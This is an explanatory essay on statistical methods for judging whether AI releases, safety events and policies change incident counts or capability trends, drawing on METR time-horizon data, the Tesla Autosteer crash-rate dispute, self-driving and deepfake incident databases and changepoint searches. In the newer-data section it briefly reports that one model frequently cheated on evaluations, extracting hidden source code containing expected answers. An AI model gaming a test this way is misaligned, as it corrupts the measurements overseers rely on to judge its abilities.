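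For AI progress, the choice is mostly between steady doubling and faster or slower growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that steady doubling fitted models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which looks like steady doubling until it flattens, so small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimated ceilings.

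Projections from a straight line and from steady doubling differ noticeably even over a few months. METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later. Extending a straight line through these two values for another 73 days gives 390 minutes, while steady doubling gives 501 minutes.

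### The length of the window

More data normally make an estimate more precise, and for a slope the gain is especially large. The formulas that Wang and colleagues give imply that doubling the number of equally spaced months reduces the variance of the slope by a factor of about eight. If n is the number of months in the window, h the number of months projected beyond it, and s the typical scatter of a single month around the line, the standard error of the baseline is:

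s × √[1/n + (h + (n − 1)/2)² ÷ (n(n² − 1)/12)]

The term 1/n reflects uncertainty about the level in the middle of the window. The rest comes from uncertainty about the slope, which grows with the distance from that midpoint. The table gives the standard error as a multiple of s:

| Months in the window | One month ahead | Six months ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.93 | 2.07 | 3.49 |
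| 12 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 48 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

With six months of data, a projection one year ahead has a standard error 3.5 times the typical scatter of monthly values around the trend, so only a very large effect would stand out. This figure assumes that months are independent and the trend is straight, so the true error is usually larger.

But a long window may include a period when the count grew at a different rate. Suppose a count grows by 2% a month for three years and then by 6% a month for a fourth year. At the end of that year, a company releases a model that has no effect on the count, and the 6% growth continues. A constant-growth trend fitted to all four years gives too much weight to the slow period. The count would be 32% above this baseline in the first month after the release and 88% above it after a year. This excess could be highly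 statistically significant.

A window covering only the fourth year would avoid the bias, but the standard error of its slope would be eight times that of the four-year window. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that more observations give a study more power to detect an effect, but they warn against using older data when the trend has changed substantially, and recommend inspecting a plot first. A plot helps when the change is obvious, but in a noisy series, two analysts may see the current trend beginning at different dates. Methods that estimate the break from the data can help to decide between those dates.

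### Three doubling times from one table

METR's data on AI progress show how much the window can matter. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) published a table in January with three doubling times for the frontier: 197 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5, and METR later measured its horizon at 719 minutes. To judge whether the new model was ahead of the trend, an analyst can project Opus 4.5's 320 minutes forward:

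expected horizon = 320 × 2^(73 ÷ doubling time)

The last two columns start the projection from OpenAI's GPT-5 instead. METR measured GPT-5 at 214 minutes, and it came out 182 days before Opus 4.6.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Expected, from Opus 4.5 | Apparent excess | Expected, from GPT-5 | Apparent excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 414 min | 74% | 407 min | 77% |
| 2023 | 131 days | 471 min | 53% | 561 min | 28% |
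| 2024 | 89 days | 566 min | 27% | 889 min | −19% |

Opus 4.6 was therefore anywhere from 77% above the trend to 19% below it. Projecting from a single model carries any error in that model's measurement, and any real lead or lag the model had, into the baseline. Projecting from the fitted line would reduce this problem, but the result would still depend on the window.

METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Projecting forward from Opus 4.5 at those rates gives predictions of 438 to 513 minutes, a narrower range than the 414 to 566 minutes across the three windows. METR calculated the interval by resampling its tasks and test runs, so it does not include uncertainty about which window to use.

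The trend since 2019 covers the most time, but METR had to combine old and new measurements because it did not test the earliest models on its new tasks. The trend since 2024 describes recent progress best if the speed-up is lasting. *METR Time Horizons* notes that when METR first suggested progress might have accelerated in 2024, its estimate rested on only six data points. The essay accepts the faster pace but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once a sizeable share of spending on computing power goes to reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. The window since 2023 is a compromise between the two, but the data do not show that it is the correct choice.

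The choice of trend matters much more when projecting further ahead. One year after Opus 4.5, the three trends predict horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher's forecasts for software engineering, made a month before the essay, already seemed much too conservative.

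The 320 and 719 minutes are also not strictly comparable. In March, METR (2026) removed a mistaken penalty that had made its fitted success curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 include it, but the 320 minutes come from the January table, which predates it. METR's earlier estimate for Opus 4.6, which used the same method as the January table, was about 14.5 hours, or 870 minutes. Using that estimate raises the excess over the projections from Opus 4.5 to 110%, 85% and 54%.

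Other reasonable choices reduce the excess. When METR used only tasks that it had not made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% to 431 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. The lower figure is 4% above the slowest trend projected from Opus 4.5 but 8% and 24% below the other two. This comparison is also rough because the starting value of 320 minutes includes the public tasks, though excluding them usually changed other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. METR considers the mix of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. Some of this error cancels in comparisons between models because they attempt the same tasks, but a single model 27% above its baseline is still little evidence that progress has accelerated.

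### Newer data and a moving baseline

Later measurements have not settled the question. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Even a precisely calculated departure from the trend would mostly reflect the scoring rule for such a model.

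METR released new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. It says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but METR's original figure in March 2025 was about seven months.

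New tasks can change the baseline as well as the latest values. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, without any new model. An analyst who compares a horizon from November with a trend from January could therefore mistake the effect of the new tasks for faster progress. To avoid this, the analyst would need results for the older models on the same tasks.

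METR also investigated progress at Anthropic, with access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in its 5 November report that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

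That baseline covers 19 months, and METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were a quarter higher than the pace in that window, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The ratio also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's document for Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with otherwise unchanged growth, which would be a level change in a segmented regression. He thinks the internal models rule this out and point to a slope change, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can check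 little of this.

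## Comparing with a measure of use or an unaffected series

Averages and projected trends both predict a series from its own past, so they work only if nothing else that affects the series changes at the time of the event. A model release usually breaks this condition because it also attracts new users and makes journalists more alert to AI. A longer series of counts would not solve this problem.

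Suppose a trend predicts 100 incidents in the month after a release, and the database records 150. If the release also raised use to 60% above its own trend, the old rate of harm per use would have produced 160 incidents. The count is then 50% above its trend, while harm per use is 6% lower than before. Both results are correct. An analyst should leave in the growth in use that the release caused when testing whether the release led to more harm in total, and take that growth out when testing whether the new model is safer than the old one.

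Incident counts can rise sharply with use. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined faults in Microsoft's own incident records, such as slow responses and failed deployments. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the number of incidents rose to nearly ten times its level in the GPT-3.5 period. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to the millions of users the GPT models attracted. Press coverage cannot have inflated these records as it inflates a news-based database. But people, including customers, reported 38% of the generative AI incidents, so more users also meant more chances for someone to notice a fault. The paper omits the actual counts because of company policy, so readers cannot work out whether the service became more or less reliable per request.

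### Dividing by use

The most direct correction is to divide incidents by exposure and compare the resulting rates:

relative effect = (incidents after ÷ use after) ÷ (incidents before ÷ use before)

A result of 1 means that the rate did not change. The offset described earlier makes the same correction within a trend model.

Dividing incidents by use assumes that, if the systems had stayed equally safe, incidents would have grown in proportion to use. This assumption fails when the kind of use changes. Suppose ordinary chatbot conversations lead to 1 incident per million and conversations about a personal crisis lead to 100 per million. If crisis conversations grow from 1% to 2% of the total, the overall rate rises from 1.99 to 2.98 per million. The chatbot would seem about 50% more dangerous, although it behaved as before in both kinds of conversation.

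Dividing by use also leaves any change in reporting uncorrected.

The incident count and the measure of use must also cover the same systems and places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided 39 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) between December 2020 and November 2024, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The incidents come from several jurisdictions but the miles only from California, so a robotaxi crash in Arizona would raise the rate even though miles driven there aren't counted.

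In the same period, the monthly count of incidents stayed almost flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. Over four years, the fall in the rate would total 1.1 incidents per million miles, which is large compared with the average of 1.67. But the p-value is 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if there were no real trend, and the data are consistent with safer driving but do not establish it.

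For many kinds of AI, there are no records of use, so analysts have to find a substitute. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular tools. Stars indicate interest in a tool but don't measure how many deepfakes people made with it.

### The dispute over Tesla's Autosteer

A dispute about Tesla's cars shows how much a result can depend on the measure of use. After a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated the system. The agency compared crashes in which an airbag deployed, per mile driven, before and after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) gives a crash rate almost 40% lower after installation.

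NHTSA did not publish the crash counts or mileage behind this figure. Quality Control Systems Corp., a data analysis company, requested them in February 2017, sued for them in June and received them 641 days after its request. Its 2019 report, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, describes the data.

NHTSA's totals produce the published result. There were 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it, so the rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles.

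The problem lies in the miles before installation. For each car, Tesla could supply the last odometer reading before installation, the first reading after it and the most recent reading. If the first two were the same, the car's exact mileage at installation was known. If they differed, NHTSA left out the miles between them. If the reading before installation was missing, NHTSA counted no miles before installation but still counted the crashes. The rates below follow from the crashes and miles that Quality Control Systems Corp. lists for each group:

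| Mileage data for the car | Cars | Crashes per million miles before | Crashes per million miles after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 0.76 | 1.21 | +59% |
| Different readings before and after installation | 8,881 | 1.59 | 0.71 | −55% |
| Reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 crashes, no miles | 0.59 | Unknown |
| No reading near installation | 14,791 | 3 crashes, no miles | 0.77 | Unknown |
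| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 1.33 | 0.81 | −39% |

NHTSA treated the 14,791 cars without a reading near installation as sold with Autosteer already installed. This is plausible for most of them, though the data placed three cars' crashes before installation. The 14,260 cars with only a later reading are a more serious problem, because NHTSA counted none of the distance they had driven by then as mileage before Autosteer. In total, readings showed that 28,904 cars had driven before installation or before the first reading after it, but NHTSA counted miles before Autosteer for only about half of them.

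Missing miles make the crash rate before installation too high, which exaggerates the later fall. About 41 million more miles before installation would have made NHTSA's two rates equal. Among the 8,881 cars with two different readings, the gap between the readings totaled about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the miles that NHTSA counted before installation. The crash rate for this group fell by 77% if all of those miles came after installation, but rose by about 60% if they all came before it.

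The cars with exact mileage avoid this problem, and their crash rate rose by 59%. But they are only 13% of the fleet and had 96 crashes. If crashes are independent, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.04 to 2.4, so the rise could be very small. Quality Control Systems also fitted a regression that adjusted for mileage and found that Autosteer multiplied the odds of a crash by 2.4. The same regression implied that cars which drove further were less likely to crash, which is hard to believe. Quality Control Systems said this might mean that even these data were unreliable, but also suggested that repairs after a crash might have kept cars off the road.

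Even complete mileage data would not have isolated the effect of Autosteer. NHTSA stated in a footnote that its rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was in use. Tesla had also introduced automatic emergency braking and other safety features before Autosteer, so some of the miles driven before Autosteer came from cars that lacked those features too. Quality Control Systems cites an analysis of insurance data by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which found 13% fewer collision claims with Autopilot enabled but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

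NHTSA later played down the result. After another fatal crash in March 2018, Tesla again cited the 40% figure. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the agency called its analysis a "cursory comparison" and said that it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". Insurance Journal (2019), in its coverage of the re-analysis, described the original finding as one that Tesla had promoted. NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the re-analysis "with interest" and would comment as appropriate (*Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*).

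The re-analysis gives good reason to reject the 40% figure. It gives much weaker reason to believe that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous.

### Adding a group that the event did not affect

Quality Control Systems pointed out that NHTSA could have studied Teslas of the same models and years that never received Autopilot. Their crash rates would have shown how much safety changed over the same period for other reasons, such as weather, traffic or new braking software.

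Analysts call this design difference-in-differences. They measure the change in the group that the event affected and subtract the change in a comparison group:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose crashes per million miles fell from 1.3 to 0.8 in cars with Autosteer and from 1.3 to 1.0 in cars without it. The estimated effect of Autosteer would be −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. An estimate based only on crash rates before and after installation would be −0.5, because it would include the fall that also occurred in cars without Autosteer.

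The design requires parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. As with any baseline, nobody can check this assumption directly for the period after the event. The groups can start at different levels. People who paid for Autopilot may always have driven more carefully than people who did not, and this difference cancels as long as it stays constant.

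Whether two trends are parallel also depends on the scale. Suppose monthly incidents rise from 100 to 150 in the affected group and from 40 to 60 in the comparison group. In absolute numbers, the affected group rose by 50 and the comparison group by 20, so the event seems to have added 30 incidents. In percentages, both groups grew by 50%, so the event seems to have had no effect. Percentages are usually the better choice when incidents grow with use, but the analyst has to choose the scale from knowledge of the series, because the four numbers are consistent with either choice.

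The result also depends on which comparison group the analyst picks. Synthetic control reduces the freedom to pick a convenient one. The analyst builds the comparison from several unaffected series:

baseline = w1 × series 1 + w2 × series 2 + …

The weights w1, w2 and so on cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A computer calculates the weights that make the weighted average match the affected series before the event as closely as possible.

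Suppose an affected region had 25, 30 and 35 incidents in the three years before the event. One unaffected region had 10, 12 and 14, and another had 30, 36 and 42. Adding 0.25 times the first unaffected region's counts to 0.75 times the second's gives the affected region's counts exactly. If the unaffected regions have 15 and 47 incidents in the year after the event, the baseline for the affected region is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 47 = 39. If it actually has 45, the estimated effect is 6 incidents.

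This method assumes that weights that matched the series before the event would have kept matching it afterwards. Three years of pre-event data are far too few to support that assumption, because with enough regions to choose from, some weighted mix of them will fit three yearly values by chance. A match over a long period with several rises and falls is more convincing.

The method also fails when the affected series is outside the range of the others, because a weighted average always falls within that range. Mengesha and colleagues put OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main generative AI platforms at roughly 60% to 75% in 2024 and 2025. No weighted average of rival chatbots could match ChatGPT's number of users or, probably, its number of incidents. An analyst could compare growth rates or incidents per user instead, if the companies published the data.

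### Who is unaffected by a worldwide release?

Both methods need a series that the event did not affect. When a law applies in one state, researchers can use the other states for comparison, but a model released worldwide on one day leaves very few candidates, and each has a weakness.

Countries where the company does not offer the model could serve as a comparison, but some of their residents will reach it through a foreign connection, and others will use local models built in response. News-based databases cover incidents reported in English better than other incidents, so they may record too few incidents in those countries for a comparison.

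A release can affect rival chatbots, which makes them a flawed comparison group even though they face similar press coverage and have similar users. A popular release draws users away from rivals, which lowers their incident counts and makes the new model look worse by comparison. It can also push rivals to release models of their own. Difference-in-differences measures the effect on the treated group minus the effect on the comparison group. If a release adds 10 incidents a month to one chatbot and removes 4 from another, the estimate is 14. If it instead adds 4 to the other, the estimate is 6.

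Other kinds of AI incident in the same database may be more useful. The release of a chatbot should not change how self-driving cars behave, but new editors or a wave of interest in AI could raise the recorded number of both chatbot and self-driving incidents. Subtracting the growth in self-driving incidents from the growth in chatbot incidents would then remove some of the change in reporting. It would remove the right amount only if the release increased journalists' interest in both subjects equally. Self-driving incidents are also rare and depend on how far the cars drive, so subtracting them would add a lot of noise.

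Measures of AI progress have the same difficulty. If one company pauses training, the rivals it would naturally be compared with may speed up to take advantage of the pause, or may pause too because the same incident alarmed them.

Companies could create better comparisons by running experiments. A developer could give a new safety filter to a random half of its accounts for a month, then compare harmful conversations in that half with those in the control group. Outsiders could not do this from a public incident database, because news reports seldom include which version of a filter was running.

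### Self-driving incidents in the press and in official reports

A measure of use or a comparison group can correct a count only if the count tracks the underlying incidents reasonably well. Abraham and colleagues tested whether the AIID does this for self-driving cars by comparing it with the collision reports that companies must send to the California DMV.

The AIID series contains 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of months and never more than four in a month. The DMV received as many as 22 collision reports in a month. Abraham and colleagues say the two series overlap for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. They do not explain the discrepancy, so it is somewhat uncertain which months the results below cover.

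The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so a straight-line relationship would account for about 1.5% of the variation in either one. Because news reports might arrive later than official ones, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months. With 85 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 to differ significantly from zero, and neither of these does.

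They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", using the number of incidents and its recent direction. The AIID and DMV series received the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

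kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This figure slightly understates the agreement. The AIID contained no incident in 46 of the 85 months, so the rules automatically gave those months the phase "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series never received that phase, so the two series could not agree then. In the other 39 months, agreement was still weak, with 13 matches compared with about 8 expected by chance.

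The two series also seemed to change at different times. Abraham and colleagues searched each one for changepoints, dates at which its typical level shifts:

| Changepoint | AIID | DMV |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | | Yes |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | | Yes |
| October 2022 | Yes | |
| August 2023 | | Yes |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

Only two of the five changepoints in the DMV collision reports also appear in the AIID series. An analyst with only the AIID would have missed the shift in April 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing, and might have looked for the cause of an October 2022 change that does not appear in the DMV reports.

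Abraham and colleagues treat the DMV reports as the closest available approximation to the truth. That is reasonable for the number of collisions in California, but the reports give a minor scrape the same weight as a serious injury. The AIID covers more places and mostly contains cases that journalists considered important. It also included Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which require human supervision and do not belong in a count of fully autonomous cars. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the two sources count different things, but it is still a strong reason not to use the AIID count as a measure of how often self-driving cars crash.

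Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can find some of what the statistics miss by reading the incident reports. They left out the Tesla cases and picked three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, a crash in June 2022 that marked the expansion of its competitor Cruise, and the Cruise accident of October 2023. The reading is sensible but isn't an independent test, because people who know the industry already know how these events turned out. The experts also assumed that developers avoid making their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. Under that assumption, they could detect a change in use but could hardly conclude that a new version of the software had made the cars less safe.

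### Seventeen events and the Cruise suspension

Abraham and colleagues also used the AIID series to measure the effects of 17 events in the history of self-driving cars. The events were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. For each event, they compared the average level of incidents in the six months before with the average in the six months after. This is the comparison of averages described earlier, with short, equal windows.

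Because so many tests can produce false positives, Abraham and colleagues adjusted the p-values for their number. None of the effects was significant after this correction, and their directions bore little relation to what anyone would expect:

| Expected effect | Incidents fell | Little change | Incidents rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer incidents | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| More incidents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

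Half of the events that should have reduced incidents seemed to increase them, partly because the windows of different events overlapped. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber suspended its tests within nine days. Because the analysis used whole months, the crash and the suspension had the same windows and the same estimate, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. The crash therefore seems to have reduced incidents, although the suspension is a more plausible cause.

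In other cases, one event fell inside the window used to measure another. The US government issued its first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016, and the six months before it include the fatal Tesla crash in May and the publicity that followed. Incidents were 1.17 standard deviations lower in the six months after the policy, but at least part of that fall could be a return to normal after an unusually bad period.

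Abraham and colleagues describe the lack of significant results as informative, because companies respond to accidents so quickly that the effects of the crash and the response cancel out within six months. This may be true of Uber, but the data contain too few incidents to reveal most real effects. With 75 incidents in 128 months, a typical six-month window contains three or four, so even a measure that halved the number of incidents would be very hard to tell apart from chance. The 17 tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the events mattered.

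In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise then suspended its operations. In the AIID series, incidents were 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. In the official reports, however, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Abraham and colleagues attribute the apparent rise in the AIID series to a surge in press coverage.

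The apparent rise is also very small, and a couple of extra news stories were enough to give the measured effect of the suspension the wrong sign. If the score is based on ordinary monthly counts, whose variance Abraham and colleagues give as 0.75, then 0.37 standard deviations is about 0.3 incidents a month, or roughly two extra incidents in half a year.

The suspension ended Cruise's reported collisions because its cars stopped driving. With almost no miles driven afterward, there is no meaningful collision rate to compare with the rate before the suspension. Collisions would have fallen just as much if Cruise's cars had been the safest on the road. The fall also doesn't show how many collisions the suspension prevented overall, since some passengers must have switched to other cars. Comparing Cruise with Waymo would not fully solve this, because the suspension may have increased Waymo's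 passengers, miles and collisions.

### Declining to give an estimate

When the data on use are poor and no comparison group exists, an analyst can refuse to give an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues built this option into their framework for monitoring AI incidents. The analyst first writes down a precise question, which specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

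1. Where an authoritative source measures the quantity directly, the analyst uses that figure.
2. Where no such source exists, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and web traffic.
3. If those are also missing, experts give a plausible range.
4. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains.

If the estimates are good enough, the two trends determine the classification:

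| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Anything else is "unclassifiable", which is the result Mengesha and colleagues reached for AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and victims rarely report failed attacks, so there is no good measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues did classify voice-cloning fraud, but only by measuring exposure across the general population instead of among the people fraudsters targeted, which they consider a weak substitute.

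Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows why they don't rely on database counts for such questions. A language model estimated how many cases of harm each matching AIID entry described. The 2 entries from 2024 described a total of 2 cases, and the 12 from 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of this increase came from two entries that described whole populations. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

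Depending on the method, the same database shows a sixfold rise or a rise of between 5,000 and 55,000 times. Dividing by the estimated number of relevant conversations would not help much, because that number only tripled. Mengesha and colleagues used the database total only as a lower limit on harm. Even the upper end of that total is less than 3% of their estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025, so the incident reports had almost no effect on the result.

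They classified the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. For the simulations described earlier, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The trend came out as mitigating in 58.6% of the simulations, escalating in 9.8% and unclassifiable in 31.6%.

Mengesha and colleagues report a larger unclassifiable share than their stated rule seems to produce. They count a simulation as unclassifiable when either trend is within about 5% of flat. A direct calculation with their stated errors puts only about 4% of cases in that range, with 82% mitigating and 14% escalating. They may have applied a further rule. Mitigating is about six times as likely as escalating in both their results and this calculation, so the difference does not affect the direction of the result.

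The framework is less suited to measuring the effect of a particular release or safeguard. It compares two periods, here calendar years, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that available data would rarely match the dates of a policy. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the 2025 figures combine seven months before the release with several months after it. The framework also cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

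Abraham and colleagues put more weight on the risks of waiting. They argue that decisions about whether to intervene or keep watching "cannot wait for perfect data", and point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to act on incomplete case counts. Health agencies could not measure the state of the outbreak exactly, so they described it in broad phases. Abraham and colleagues want expert panels to do the same for AI. Simon Mylius, Peter Slattery and Sean McGregor worked on both papers.

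A broad category can be as unreliable as a precise number. Abraham and colleagues' rules placed self-driving cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025, the last month of their data. There were four incidents that month, but the researchers themselves forecast a return to fewer than one a month. If a regulator had tightened restrictions in response to the category, incidents would probably have fallen soon afterwards anyway. A regulator that needs to act can do so without estimating whether failures are becoming more common. It could restrict a system because a failure might kill people. To claim afterwards that the restriction reduced failures, however, it would need records of use and incidents from before the restriction took effect.

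## Letting the data date the change

In all the comparisons so far, the analyst picks an event, splits the series at its date and measures the difference between the two parts. Some difference nearly always appears, because two stretches of a noisy series rarely have the same average and slope. The analyst may also have picked the event because the series already seemed to change around then.

A changepoint search looks for the date at which the level or slope of a series changes most, without using the date of the event. If a model release raised the number of incidents, the search should place a break close to the release. If the break comes a year earlier, something else probably started the rise, even if incidents were much higher after the release than before it. The search can also find unexpected breaks, such as one caused by a new rule for what a database accepts.

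A match between a break in the data and an event is only modest evidence that the event mattered. AI companies release notable models so often that almost any month is close to a release, and an analyst who looks for an explanation after seeing the date will usually find one. The absence of a break is also weak evidence that an event had no effect, because noise can hide a small or gradual change.

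### Why a search needs a stricter test

To search for one break, a computer tries each possible date. It fits one level or trend to the data before the date and another to the data after it, then adds up the squared distances between the data and the fitted lines. It picks the date with the smallest sum.

Even a series of pure noise has a best date, so the analyst has to test whether the break is larger than chance would produce. If the analyst fixed the date in advance, a level change passes the usual 5% test when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A search reports the largest change among many dates, and the largest of many chance results tends to be large. With 20 independent dates, at least one would pass by chance 64% of the time:

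1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Neighbouring dates share almost all their data, so the risk in a real search grows more slowly than this, but it is still well above 5%. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out suitable thresholds in 1993. For a single level change anywhere in the middle 70% of a long series, the estimated change has to be at least about 2.9 standard errors from zero.

Analysts leave the ends of a series out of the search because a few unusual months there can easily look like a new level. In five years of monthly counts, leaving out 15% at each end excludes the last nine months, so analysts cannot use the search to assess a recent release.

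Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the best-fitting dates, and the analyst tests whether one break is better than none, two better than one, and so on. Bai and Perron also showed how to put a confidence interval around each date. When a break is small compared with the noise, the interval can be wide enough to include several events.

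The result of the search also depends on the shape the analyst allows between breaks. Suppose incidents rise by the same number every month and nothing else happens. A search that allows only flat levels will still put a break in the middle of the series, because two flat levels remove about three quarters of the squared error that a single level leaves. In a growing series, the analyst has to include the trend in the model or remove it first.

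### How PELT chooses the number of breaks

More breaks always improve the fit. With enough of them, every month has its own level and the error is zero. PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, is a widely used algorithm that limits the number by charging a fixed price for each break. It looks for the set of breaks with the lowest total cost:

total cost = squared error within segments + penalty × number of breaks

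Suppose the monthly counts are 2, 3, 2, 3, 6, 7, 6, 7. With no break, the average is 4.5 and the squared error is 34. A break in the middle gives averages of 2.5 and 6.5 and reduces the error by 32, to 2, so PELT adds this break if the penalty is below 32. Splitting either half again would reduce the error by at most a third of a unit per break, so PELT would do so only if the penalty were lower than that. A lower penalty produces more breaks because smaller reductions in error are then enough to exceed it.

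A series of 103 months has more than 10^30 possible sets of breaks. PELT avoids trying them all by working through the series from the start and discarding dates that can no longer be the latest break in the best solution. It still finds the exact minimum for the chosen penalty.

No penalty is right for every series. Abraham and colleagues, who used PELT for the self-driving changepoints described earlier, tried values from 0.5 to 10 and chose one partly by how well the breaks matched known events. This is a reasonable way to produce a readable chart, but because it uses the events to choose the breaks, a match between the two is not independent evidence that the events mattered.

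### The deepfake break of March 2022

Abraham and colleagues also applied PELT to deepfakes, where there is no official count to check the result against. They used 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated from March 2017 to September 2025. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After they adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, PELT placed the main break in March 2022.

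The adjustment works in three steps:

1. A count model predicts each month's incidents from a curved time trend, Google searches for "deepfake" and a measure of tool availability.
2. The measure of tool availability is the GitHub star count described earlier, with older stars losing half their weight every 24 months. It enters the model as an offset, like miles driven.
3. The adjusted score is the logarithm of the observed count minus the logarithm of the predicted count. PELT then searches this score for changes in level.

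Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake risk shifted before the change was visible in the raw counts. They write that the break coincides with the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but the dates do not support this. Their own appendix says Roop set off the viral explosion of 2023, which began at least nine months after the break. FaceFusion came later, as Roop's successor.

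The release of a tool is also an awkward explanation for a break in the adjusted score, even when the dates fit, because the score already accounts for tool availability. The stars for Roop and FaceFusion are part of the availability measure, so if a new tool raises incidents and availability in proportion, the score stays the same. A break means that incidents changed by more than the model predicts from tools, searches and the time trend.

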